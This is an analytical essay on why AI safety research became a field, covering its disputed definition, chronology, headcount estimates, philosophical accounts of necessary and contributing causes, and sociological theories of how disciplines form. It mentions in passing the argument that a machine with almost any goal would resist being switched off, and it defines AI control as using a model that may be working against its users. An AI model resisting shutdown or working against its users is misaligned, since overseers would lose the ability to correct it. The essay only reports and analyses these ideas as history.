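# Why AI safety research emerged as a field, and which factors were necessary

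## What AI safety research is and how the field grew

AI safety research is the organised study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially advanced systems that people fail to control. Much of it is technical. Researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its makers intended (alignment), work out what a neural network computes internally (interpretability), and test models for dangerous abilities (evaluation). Others study what companies and governments should require of developers, which is usually called AI governance.

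In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described machines that might outgrow human control. The first organisation to take up the problem did so 35 years later and had three founders. By 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, in about a hundred organisations. It had become a field, meaning a research community with shared problems, paid positions, places to publish and a way to train newcomers. The arguments themselves, the values of the people who joined, the websites and institutes where they met, a few wealthy donors, and the progress of machine learning all clearly helped, but it is harder to say whether the field could have developed without any one of them.

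### A disputed boundary

To explain why AI safety emerged as a field, we need to know what belongs to it, and people in the field disagree about that. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) test the simplest answer, which they call the Safety Conception. On this definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two places where the field's practice departs from it.

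One concerns which harms count. The main stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Under the Safety Conception, studies of biased hiring software or privacy breaches are also AI safety research, but many in the field treat such work as marginal or as part of another field.

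Some writers define AI safety by its method, as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and manages them. This definition includes tests of whether an image classifier survives deliberate tampering. It excludes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, and proposals to license very large training runs, though both are familiar parts of the field.

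Harding and Kirk-Giannini still recommend the broad definition. They think it explains why philosophy about power-seeking machines and engineering work on detecting anomalies belong together. They also expect it to reduce more harm, because funders and officials would then judge each project on its merits. Their argument concerns what the term ought to mean, but how people actually use it is more useful to a historian, because that affected whom they hired, funded and worked with.

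Co-authorship gives some idea of how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and present-day social harm, from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were on safety alone, 2,959 were on ethics alone and 609 were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Many of these authors still had some link to the other field, since 51% were classed as mixed, but the label is coarse because a single keyword from the other field is enough for an author to count.

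Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, raise a different objection to the narrow picture. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the most common concern was noisy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether a machine would let people correct it or shut it down. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology reliable. However, they searched databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which favours reliability engineering, and they did not cover the online forums where much of the early discussion took place. The review is therefore good evidence of what engineers publish but weaker evidence of who built the field.

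Accounts differ on how the word "safety" became linked to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse, but two of them are compatible because one traces the meaning of the word and the other describes the community that adopted it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. It treats the inclusion of existential risk and systemic injustice as a later stretching of the concept. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger recalls that people already worried about extinction adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015. He says they did so to make their concern respectable, by widening it to matters such as self-driving cars that do not crash. Krueger is a participant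 giving his own view of other people's motives.

Any explanation of why the field emerged depends heavily on how broadly the field is defined. Under the broadest definition, its existence needs little explanation, because aircraft, medicines and the internet all acquired safety research and AI was unlikely to be an exception. It is harder to explain why a narrower community formed around the loss of control over advanced AI systems years before anyone had built one.

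### Existence, date and character

Someone who says that a donor or a website "caused" AI safety research may be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim is that a factor was necessary for the field to exist at all. Applied to the first institute, it would imply that if the institute had never opened, nobody today would be paid to study how people might lose control of AI. A more modest claim is about when the field began. Good's paper appeared in 1965 and the first organisation in 2000, and a claim of this kind would help explain why the gap was not twenty years shorter or longer. A third kind of claim is about the field's character, meaning the questions, methods and people it ended up with. Before 2014, for instance, its researchers mostly reasoned in theory about ideal agents that maximise expected value, whereas a field founded by control engineers might have started with autopilots.

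A cause can matter greatly for one of these outcomes and hardly at all for another. For example, a grant that made the field emerge five years earlier would partly explain when it emerged, but the field would have existed without the grant.

### A short chronology

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the history of "AI existential safety", which is narrower than AI safety as a whole, into three eras. Until about 2000 there was only speculation. The best-known example is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. In the second era, Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast such worries in the language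 of decision theory. That era ended with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Since then, the field has gained substantial funding and many researchers, and it now includes experiments on real systems as well as theory.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good published his paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
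| 2005 | Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| February 2009 | The discussion site LessWrong opened |
| July 2014 | Bostrom published *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, brought AI researchers and their critics together at a conference in Puerto Rico |
| June 2016 | Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an early technical agenda |
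| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, with leading scientists and company heads among its signatories, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| First half of 2026 | Safety papers made up 8.3% of those accepted at ICLR and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and an estimate from the spring put the whole year's graduates of research fellowships at 2,000 to 2,500 |

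The volume with Good's paper carries a 1965 copyright, though some bibliographies give 1966. The exact day in 2000 comes from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By MIRI's own account, its founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, so that year marks the founding of an organisation more than the start of safety research. Burden and colleagues say the institute originally aimed to build advanced AI that would be safe, and later turned from creating such a system to studying its dangers, though they cannot date the change. They date its change of name to 2012, while the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 2013.

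The two organisations that started the field, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI, were no longer central to its technical work by the time it was large. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. MIRI now focuses on persuading the public and governments to stop AI development.

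### Three movements around the field

Three overlapping movements supplied many of the field's early members and much of its money.

The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, both online and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to reason better using probability theory and research on cognitive bias, and they have discussed the future of AI from the start.

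Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It formed around 2009 to 2011. In its first projects, members urged people to give more to charities that fight global poverty and to choose careers based on how much they would help others. Reducing the risk of human extinction later became one of the movement's main causes.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could matter enormously. Many effective altruists who work on poverty or animal welfare do not hold this view.

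Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observe that the focus on existential risk from AI is closely tied to all three, and that this puts off researchers who care about safe systems but share none of these outlooks. The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute both opened before effective altruism existed, which limits what the movements can explain.

### How large the field is

The most detailed headcount comes from one person, McAleese (2025). For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he listed every organisation he could find, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each devoted to AI safety. His total was about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 had been 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential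 risk from AI?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the same total of about 400.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs, 2022 estimate | 300 | 100 |
| FTEs, 2025 estimate | about 600 | about 500 |
| Organisations listed, 2025 | 70 | 45 |
| Largest single entry | UK AI Security Institute (50) | European AI Office (50) |

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and found growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% a year in FTEs since 2010. These rates are rough because he assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it opened, so his model counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The model gives about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was in the field then guessed that there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. If the early numbers are inflated, real FTE growth was faster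 than 21%. However, part of the jump since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations rather than new people, which makes growth look faster than it was.

The total wrongly includes some people and leaves out others. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appears twice in the original technical list, with 10 FTEs and then 40. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to the centre did relevant work. The omissions are probably larger. The list includes few Chinese institutes, and it omits university researchers who work on safety but neither belong to a safety organisation nor use the label. McAleese accepted that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

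In 2026 a group of researchers measured the field by counting papers instead. They used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 9 papers from 2019, 101 from 2023 and 999 from 2026 as AI safety, although the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, most steeply between 2023 and 2024.

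The group also looked for links to known safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had one, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the group could obtain. Even allowing for missed links, most of the recent growth in conference papers has come from outside the dedicated organisations, among the researchers McAleese's method is most likely to miss. Conference proceedings also leave out forum posts, company reports and preprints that never reach a conference. Across all eight years the search found only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, although Redwood Research alone has about ten people working on it.

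## How to tell a necessary condition from a strong motive

People who took up AI safety research can usually say why, whether they feared human extinction or found the problem interesting. Such a motive may have been sincere and shared by every founder, yet the field may still have emerged without it. A motive was necessary only if nothing else would have led anyone to do the work in its absence.

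### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A necessary condition is something without which an outcome does not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome on its own.

Some conditions are necessary only because of what a word means. For example, a king has to be male. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, set such cases aside because we can't learn anything about causes from them. Similarly, if a research field has paid positions by definition, then money is necessary by definition too, but whether the field needed its particular funders is still an open question.

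Most causes that historians identify are neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher Mackie imagined a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned if there had been no flammable material nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to start a fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit. He called such a cause an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

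Let A be the short circuit, X the other conditions that combined with it, and Y every other combination that would have started a fire. The house burns if and only if (A and X) or Y. A is an INUS condition as long as neither A nor X is enough alone. Saying that A caused this particular fire also means that A and X were both present and that no combination in Y was.

Historians rarely know everything that belongs in X or Y. Mackie thought this harmless, since a person can know that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. That holds for a claim that A was a cause, but a claim that A was necessary means that every combination in Y also contains A, and nobody can judge that without some idea of what Y includes. Mackie's example of a necessary cause is the yellow fever virus. Some people are immune, so the virus does not make everyone it infects ill, but nobody gets yellow fever without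 it.

Goertz and Levy call a factor a contributing cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together produce the outcome but is not itself necessary. They also allow a looser kind of necessity, in which the outcome would have been very unlikely without the factor. In human affairs, this looser necessity is usually the strongest claim anyone can defend.

Another type of cause, the SUIN cause, is especially useful for thinking about founders and donors. It is a sufficient but unnecessary part of something that is itself insufficient but necessary. Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu (2009) list it in *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* as one of five kinds of cause that historical explanations normally use. A tenant must pay the rent to keep a flat, but either wages or a loan from a parent could cover it. Similarly, a research field may need money that any of several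 rich people could supply. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, compared counterfactuals about four types of condition and found those about necessary and SUIN conditions the most useful. In many arguments over whether a person was indispensable, one side is thinking of the role and the other of the person who filled it.

### Real motives that were dispensable

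Suppose that Smith and Jones commit a crime for a criminal organisation. If they had refused, its head would have sent other members, who would have committed the same crime. Mackie, who took this case from earlier writers on historical explanation, concludes that Smith and Jones did cause the crime even though it would have happened without them. Philosophers now call this causal pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced.

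Smith and Jones were what Mackie calls "necessary post factum", meaning that they belonged to every sufficient combination that was complete on the day. The backup combination was incomplete because nobody had sent the replacements. A detective who reconstructs the crime will therefore find plenty of evidence about Smith and Jones and perhaps none about their replacements. Historians of a research field are in much the same position. Founders leave letters, websites and accounts, but the people who would have founded something similar a few years later mostly leave no record of it, because someone had already done it.

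Overdetermination is different because both causes go to completion. For example, two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, and either alone would have killed him. Mackie observes that people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death.

A strong motive can be unnecessary in two ways. A researcher who joins a laboratory out of fear of extinction may also like the salary and the colleagues enough to have come for those alone, so her decision is overdetermined. Another researcher may be motivated only by fear, but the runner-up for his post wanted it for ordinary career reasons and would have done similar work, so his motive pre-empted the runner-up's. Even if every member of a field gave the same reason for joining, a survey of them would therefore not settle whether that reason was necessary. Better evidence would come from outside the membership: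 unsuccessful applicants, rival proposals, and people who worked on the same problem under another name.

Whether a motive was necessary also depends on the stage of the field. In the first years there may be no salaries or prestige, and perhaps only people with unusual conviction will put up with that. Ten years later the field may offer good jobs. The same conviction could then have been necessary for the early work but not for the later growth, even if early and late members describe their motives in identical words.

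### Which outcome, and compared with what

Which conditions are necessary depends on how one describes the outcome. The outcome could be "some field of AI safety research exists by 2026" or, more narrowly, "this field exists by 2016". Anything necessary for the broader outcome is also necessary for the narrower one, because the broader statement is true whenever the narrower one is. The reverse does not hold. A founder whose absence would have delayed everything by twelve years might be necessary for the field of 2016 but not for some field to exist by 2026. With a fine enough description, everything becomes necessary. If the outcome is a field with exactly the members it now has, each of them is trivially necessary.

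The comparison a person has in mind matters just as much. In an example Mackie borrowed, a man develops skin cancer. If someone asks why he developed it now and not earlier in life, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If someone asks why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation cannot explain the difference. Mackie called the range of cases under comparison the causal field. Similarly, "Why did a research community form around 2000 and not in 1965?" and "Why did AI get such a community when another technology did not?" are separate questions, and a factor that answers one may not help answer the other.

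Many necessary conditions are too obvious to be worth stating. There would be no AI safety research without computers, but computers exist in every history anyone seriously wants to compare. Goertz and Levy quote a similar example from the political scientist George Downs, who remarked that all armies require water and gravity. They consider a condition trivial if it is present in practically all cases, including those where the outcome does not occur.

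In *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006), the sociologist Charles Ragin built on earlier work by Bear Braumoeller and Goertz to turn this idea into a measurement. One of his examples is that almost every heroin addict in the United States once drank milk, but so did most other people. In another, social movements may need people with grievances, but such people nearly always exist, so their absence hardly ever stops a movement from forming. A government that tolerates protest is a more informative condition, because many governments do not.

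Ragin uses two measures, consistency and coverage. When cases simply have or lack a feature, consistency is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the supposed necessary condition, and coverage is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 of 20 new research fields had a wealthy early donor. Consistency is a high 0.9. But if 180 topics had such a donor and only those 18 became fields, coverage is 0.1, and having a donor does little to explain which topics succeeded. Milk drinking has very high consistency and almost no coverage. Ragin insists on checking consistency first, because asking how informative a necessary condition is makes sense only once it has been shown to be roughly necessary.

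Goertz and Levy add that when an outcome has several necessary conditions, the rarer one counts as more important. If a smoker lights a cigarette in a house with a gas leak and causes an explosion, people blame the leak, because the smoker has lit thousands of cigarettes before. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they blame the cigarette. Both the gas and the cigarette are necessary in either place, so the rule only helps decide which one deserves mention.

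Historians have argued for decades about whether the First World War depended on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Some consider it a minor cause because Europe had crisis after crisis, and another would have started the war. McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, made a similar point about the attack at Pleiku in Vietnam, which preceded the bombing of the North. "Pleikus are streetcars", he said, meaning that if you wait for one, it will come. Richard Ned Lebow replies that very few crises could have replaced the assassination. He argues that it changed the situation in Vienna and Berlin in six ways, all probably needed for war, and that leaders of at least two great powers preferred war to peace for only about two years. The dispute is about how specific the trigger had to be and how long such a trigger could have started the war. The same questions apply to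 a book or conference that supposedly launched a research field.

### Testing claims about what might have been

Max Weber described historians' classic procedure in an essay on "objective possibility", published in the first decade of the twentieth century. The historian imagines one condition removed or altered, then uses general knowledge of how people and institutions behave to judge what would probably have followed. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, quotes Weber's summary: "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones." Weber thought that a Persian victory at Marathon would probably have sent Greek culture in another direction. But he thought the two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848 mattered little if the state of the city would have produced an uprising anyway.

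E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, and other critics complain that writers choose the imaginary history that suits them. That risk is obvious in the history of a movement, because its members may like to think that the world needed them and its opponents may like to think that one eccentric donor created it. Hindsight bias is another risk. Levy reports that people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how likely that result was beforehand, though less so after working through alternative scenarios.

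The political psychologist Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed the best-known safeguard, the "minimal rewrite" rule, which is to change as little of the past as possible. An assassin missing his target is a small change, and so is a different winner of the 2000 American presidential election, which requires changing almost nothing else. Goertz and Levy explain that if a historian has to change a great deal to remove one factor, the other changes may have caused the new outcome. Levy contrasts these plausible worlds with "miracle" worlds, where the writer changes anything he likes without explaining how it came about. Miracle worlds can still help people explore a theory or notice an inconsistency in their moral views.

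For a research field, the rule works well on people and events. It is easy to imagine that a founder accepted a different job. It is much harder to imagine that nobody in 2000 cared about the distant future, since that world would also have different politics and perhaps different science. Widely shared values and general technical progress are among the likelier necessary conditions, but they are also the hardest to remove without changing much else. A smaller change, such as fewer people with those values or the same progress five years later, is easier to reason about.

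Levy adds several rules. The imagined consequences should stay fairly close in time to the change, rest on well-supported generalisations, and not contradict one another. The historian should also compare the story with competing ones. Most relevant here, he should ask whether people would have responded to the change in ways that led back to the original outcome. Levy argued, for example, that if the archduke had not been killed in 1914, German leaders who feared Russia's growing strength would have looked for another pretext for war while they could still win. Similarly, a research problem that no one is working on can attract people to it.

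It is easiest to test whether a person was necessary when the possible replacements are few and known. To judge whether the Cold War would have ended without Mikhail Gorbachev, a historian can consider what each of the handful of politicians who might have become Soviet leader in 1985 would have done. Many scholars conclude that none of them would have attempted reforms as bold. Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth disagree, because they think economic decline would probably have forced even a conservative leader to seek peace. There is no such shortlist for the founding of a research community, since nobody has to win an election or a committee vote to start one. For these cases, it helps to do what Goertz and Levy say social scientists habitually do, which is to replace the proper name with the properties that mattered, and then ask how many other people had them.

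A cause's importance also depends on its place in a chain of events, which Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu assess with a method they call sequence elaboration. If Germany's invasion of Belgium made British entry into the First World War almost automatic, most of the responsibility lies with the invasion. Similarly, if a foundation would have made a grant to any competent applicant, the decision to set up the foundation probably deserves more of the credit than the grant.

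The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defines contingency as the degree to which an outcome is sensitive to earlier conditions. In her account, an outcome is contingent if slightly different beginnings would have led elsewhere, and necessary if many different beginnings would have led to it. "Necessary" here describes the outcome rather than a condition for it, but the two ideas are connected because an outcome that many paths lead to does not depend on any particular event along one of them. Sensitivity may also change as a field grows. A project with three members can end when one falls ill, but a field with a thousand members and several funders will survive almost any single loss.

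The reasoning so far concerns causation in a single case, which *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* calls token causality. Comparison with other cases offers a partial check. In a 2008 review of *Necessary Conditions* (2003), a volume edited by Goertz and Harvey Starr, Carsten Schneider notes that Goertz alone found more than 150 claims of necessity in three decades of social science. To test such a claim, a researcher should choose cases where the outcome occurred and see whether the condition was present in each, although methods teachers usually forbid choosing cases by their outcome. One thriving field that never had a rich patron would refute the claim that every new field needs one. It would not show that AI safety research could have managed without one, since its circumstances may have been harder.

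A handful of cases is weak evidence that a condition is necessary, even if the condition was present in all of them. Ragin considers three out of three weaker evidence than 17 out of 20. If the condition were present in 65% of all cases with the outcome, chance alone would produce three out of three 27% of the time, but 17 or more out of 20 only about 4% of the time.

### An illustrative calculation

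Whether a field needed its founder depends on how many other people might have founded it. Suppose there were n such people, and each would have founded the field by a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them would have done so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the field would have appeared by that year without its actual founder is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each potential substitute independently had a 10% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one would have done so is about 27% with three substitutes and about 65% with ten. With ten, the actual founder was probably dispensable. A historian who examines the substitutes one by one and finds each unlikely to have stepped in has therefore not shown that the founder was necessary.

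Assuming independence may overstate the chance of a field, because all ten people might need the same thing before they would act, such as a persuasive book or visible progress in AI. Suppose this shared condition holds half the time, and nobody acts without it. When it holds, each person acts independently with probability 0.2. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1, but the chance of a field is now half of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 45%. In the extreme case, where all ten act together or not at all, the chance is 0.1, the same as with one person.

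| Potential founders | How they act | Chance of a field without the actual founder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Independently, p = 0.1 | 27% |
| 10 | Independently, p = 0.1 | 65% |
| 10 | p = 0.2 if a shared condition holds (half the time), otherwise 0 | 45% |
| 10 | All together or not at all, p = 0.1 | 10% |

In this example, the shared condition is necessary, but no individual person among the ten is. When there are many substitutes, it makes sense to look for necessary conditions among the things they all depended on.

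A similar calculation gives the delay. Suppose there are ten potential founders, each of whom acts at a steady rate of 2% a year, and the founder we know is the one who acted first. Without that person, the other nine have a combined rate of 18% a year, so the expected wait for a replacement is 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6 years. A substitute would appear within four years in half of such histories, but about one in six would still have none after ten.

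With only three people left, the combined rate is 6% a year and the expected wait rises to nearly 17 years. If the actual founder acted in 2000, there is a 62% chance that, without the founder, at least one of those three would have acted by 2016, and a 79% chance by 2026. The founder therefore matters more for when the field began than for whether it exists, though how much more depends on the year chosen for the comparison.

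Removing the founder might also change the other people's chances. p would rise if some of them had held back because the job was taken, and fall if others had got the idea from the founder. Published histories are a poor guide to which effect was larger, because both kinds of people appear in them as followers. The calculation also treats founding as a single act, but a field needs many people to keep joining for years afterwards.

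### Multiple discovery

The history of science provides good evidence that substitutes are common. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that this is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries that two or more people made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had at least four.

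Merton went further and suggested that many discoveries credited to one scientist would otherwise have been made by others too. Scientists often drop a project when they learn that a rival has published, which is another case of pre-emption. He took their constant fear of losing such races as a sign that they know how replaceable they are. Pre-emption also makes his thesis hard to refute, because the record looks much the same whether nobody else was close to a discovery or others would have made it but gave up early.

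The analogy with AI safety research holds for some of its ideas. Several people could separately arrive at the argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off, and they would recognise each other's versions. The analogy is weaker for the research community. Leibniz could reach the same calculus as Newton because the mathematics determined what there was to find, but nothing determines in advance whom a new community recruits, which problems it puts first or whether it publishes on a web forum or in engineering journals. The first community also tends to absorb people who might have started a second. Merton's evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that other people would have come up with the central worries, but much less reason to expect that they would have gathered followers, raised money and built institutions, and very little to expect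 that the result would have resembled the existing field.

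## How sociologists explain the rise of new research fields

If several people usually arrive at the same idea, the idea alone cannot explain why a research community forms around it. Many sociologists of science try to explain why some ideas attract a community and most do not. *The origins of new disciplines in biology*, a Linköping University project that follows 22 research areas over nearly two centuries, is based on the premise that there are always more good ideas than resources to develop them. Sociologists' explanations for why some ideas succeed range from the supply of academic jobs to how skillfully supporters present their case.

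### Jobs and experimental psychology

People in several countries had the ideas behind experimental psychology long before it became a discipline. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, argued that this is usual for new disciplines and that most such beginnings lead nowhere. In their account, an idea grows into a discipline when people see it as a way to build a new professional identity and, above all, a new kind of job.

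To find out who had founded psychology, Ben-David and Collins traced who had taught whom in Germany, Britain, France and the United States. They defined forerunners as people who had neither studied under a psychologist nor trained one, founders as people who had trained psychologists without having studied under one, and followers as the founders' students. The lasting chains of teachers and students began in Germany, above all with Wilhelm Wundt at Leipzig. Several of Wundt's American students set up laboratories like his when they returned home.

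Ben-David and Collins explained the German lead by what they called role hybridisation. According to *Wundt's first forty three years* (Robinson, 1987), most German universities created chairs of physiology in the late 1850s, and fairly young men soon held them, so a physiologist who came a little later might wait decades for a vacancy. Philosophy had more chairs, but Ben-David and Collins thought it had less scientific prestige. A physiologist who moved to philosophy could keep his standing as a scientist by using experiments to answer philosophers' questions about the mind. His students could then train for this new role from the start.

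Wundt's career fits the outline. He worked as assistant to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz at Heidelberg, but when Helmholtz left in 1871, the university chose someone else to replace him. Wundt took a chair of "inductive philosophy" at Zürich in 1874 and a philosophy chair at Leipzig in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*. At Leipzig, in 1879, he opened the first psychological laboratory to operate continuously. Danziger, in *Wilhelm Wundt and the Emergence of Experimental Psychology*, remarks that Wundt made no significant scientific discovery, although his name is inseparable from psychology's origins. That is easier to understand if the new role mattered more than any new idea.

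Historians have raised serious objections to this explanation. Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, doubts that it applies to anyone except Wundt. Even Wundt's interest in the subject cannot have come from a blocked career, because he had already called for an experimental psychology in 1862, nine years before Heidelberg passed him over. The blocked career may help to explain why he pursued that interest from a chair of philosophy.

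The new role also led to fewer jobs than the theory might suggest. By his own count, Wundt had had seventeen assistants by 1909. Ash found that five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four taught abroad, and only three obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. The other five apparently left psychology. German psychologists mostly stayed in philosophy departments, and psychology did not become an independent university discipline before the First World War. Role hybridisation may explain how German psychology started, but not how researchers in a new subject get secure positions.

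In AI safety, Good looks like a forerunner, since nobody made a career of continuing the work in his 1965 paper. Yudkowsky fits the theory less well. According to a US National Academies account of fields such as biochemistry, the founders of a discipline have usually trained in one of its parent disciplines and then taken on a new professional identity, which was often uncomfortable. Yudkowsky was self-taught and was not leaving a crowded discipline. But the theory's emphasis on jobs still applies, because it draws attention to when people could first earn a living from the problem, 35 years after Good described it.

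### From a loose group to a specialty

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied how researchers with a common interest come to work together. His main case was the phage group, whose members helped create molecular biology by studying viruses that infect bacteria. In 1972 he used it to describe four stages in the growth of a specialty. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) describes these stages in detail.

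A new field begins with what Mullins called a paradigm group, two or more established scientists who see a problem in the same new way. They may never have met. A network forms when people start to discuss their research regularly in twos and threes, and some write papers together or take on students. At this stage, few of them think of themselves as members of a group.

The network becomes a cluster when its members notice that they form a group, and often give it a name. A cluster normally has at least three researchers with doctorates and some graduate students, at one or a few institutions. Its students then find posts elsewhere and the cluster disperses. The group becomes a specialty once it has a regular way to train people and recruit them into recognised jobs. As it succeeds, the group loses some of its community spirit because its members no longer all know one another.

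Mullins identified the stages by looking at who discussed work with whom, who wrote papers together, who taught whom and who shared a laboratory. This method is useful to historians because co-authorship and employment leave records that do not depend on anyone's memory. By his standard, AI safety research was probably a cluster for most of its first two decades. It had a few paid researchers and a strong group identity well before it had a regular way to train newcomers.

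Most groups never get that far. Mullins thought the main difference was whether members shared a research programme or moved from one problem to the next. Groups also needed a good organiser, a place to train students, and money. Harvey objects that Mullins did not try to explain how some groups get these resources and others do not, and that he supported the general model with only a few unsystematic examples.

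In the middle of the twentieth century, charities that raised money to fight polio and cancer paid for a great deal of virus research, as Creager notes in *The paradox of the phage group*. Phage biologists benefited because the organisms they studied happened to be viruses. A model of how scientists form groups could not have predicted this support, which affected how fast the phage group could grow.

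### Scientific and intellectual movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) propose that people change a discipline in much the same way as they build a social movement. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or other intellectual project despite resistance from other scientists or intellectuals.

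Such a movement has a more or less coherent programme, which its core members consciously pursue and which conflicts with what most people in the discipline expect of good work. Its aims may be to study a neglected topic, introduce a theory or method, or redraw the boundaries between disciplines. Frickel and Gross call every movement political because its members want to change who gets jobs, money and attention. Members coordinate their efforts, and the movement lasts only until it fails or becomes an ordinary part of intellectual life.

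The definition includes resistance, so a group whose colleagues welcomed its ideas would not count as a movement. We therefore can't learn anything about causes from the fact that every such movement met resistance. AI safety research fit the definition better in 2005, when most AI researchers ignored or dismissed the subject, than it does in 2026, when leading conferences accept hundreds of papers on it.

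Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when movements emerge and succeed.

| Condition | Outcome | How they state the link |
|---|---|---|
| High-status thinkers object to the main intellectual tendencies of the day | The movement emerges | "more likely" |
| Structural conditions give the movement access to key resources | The movement succeeds | "more likely" |
| Members have local sites where they can meet potential recruits | The movement succeeds | the greater the access, the "more likely" |
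| Members frame their ideas in ways that resonate with people in the discipline | The movement succeeds | "contingent upon" this work |

High-status people matter because breaking with a discipline's accepted views is risky, and people with secure posts and reputations are best able to take that risk. One of the paper's examples is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the sociologist Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life. Complaints may also come from newcomers. In *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, Little cites the paper's example of women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the field's accepted wisdom did not match their experience.

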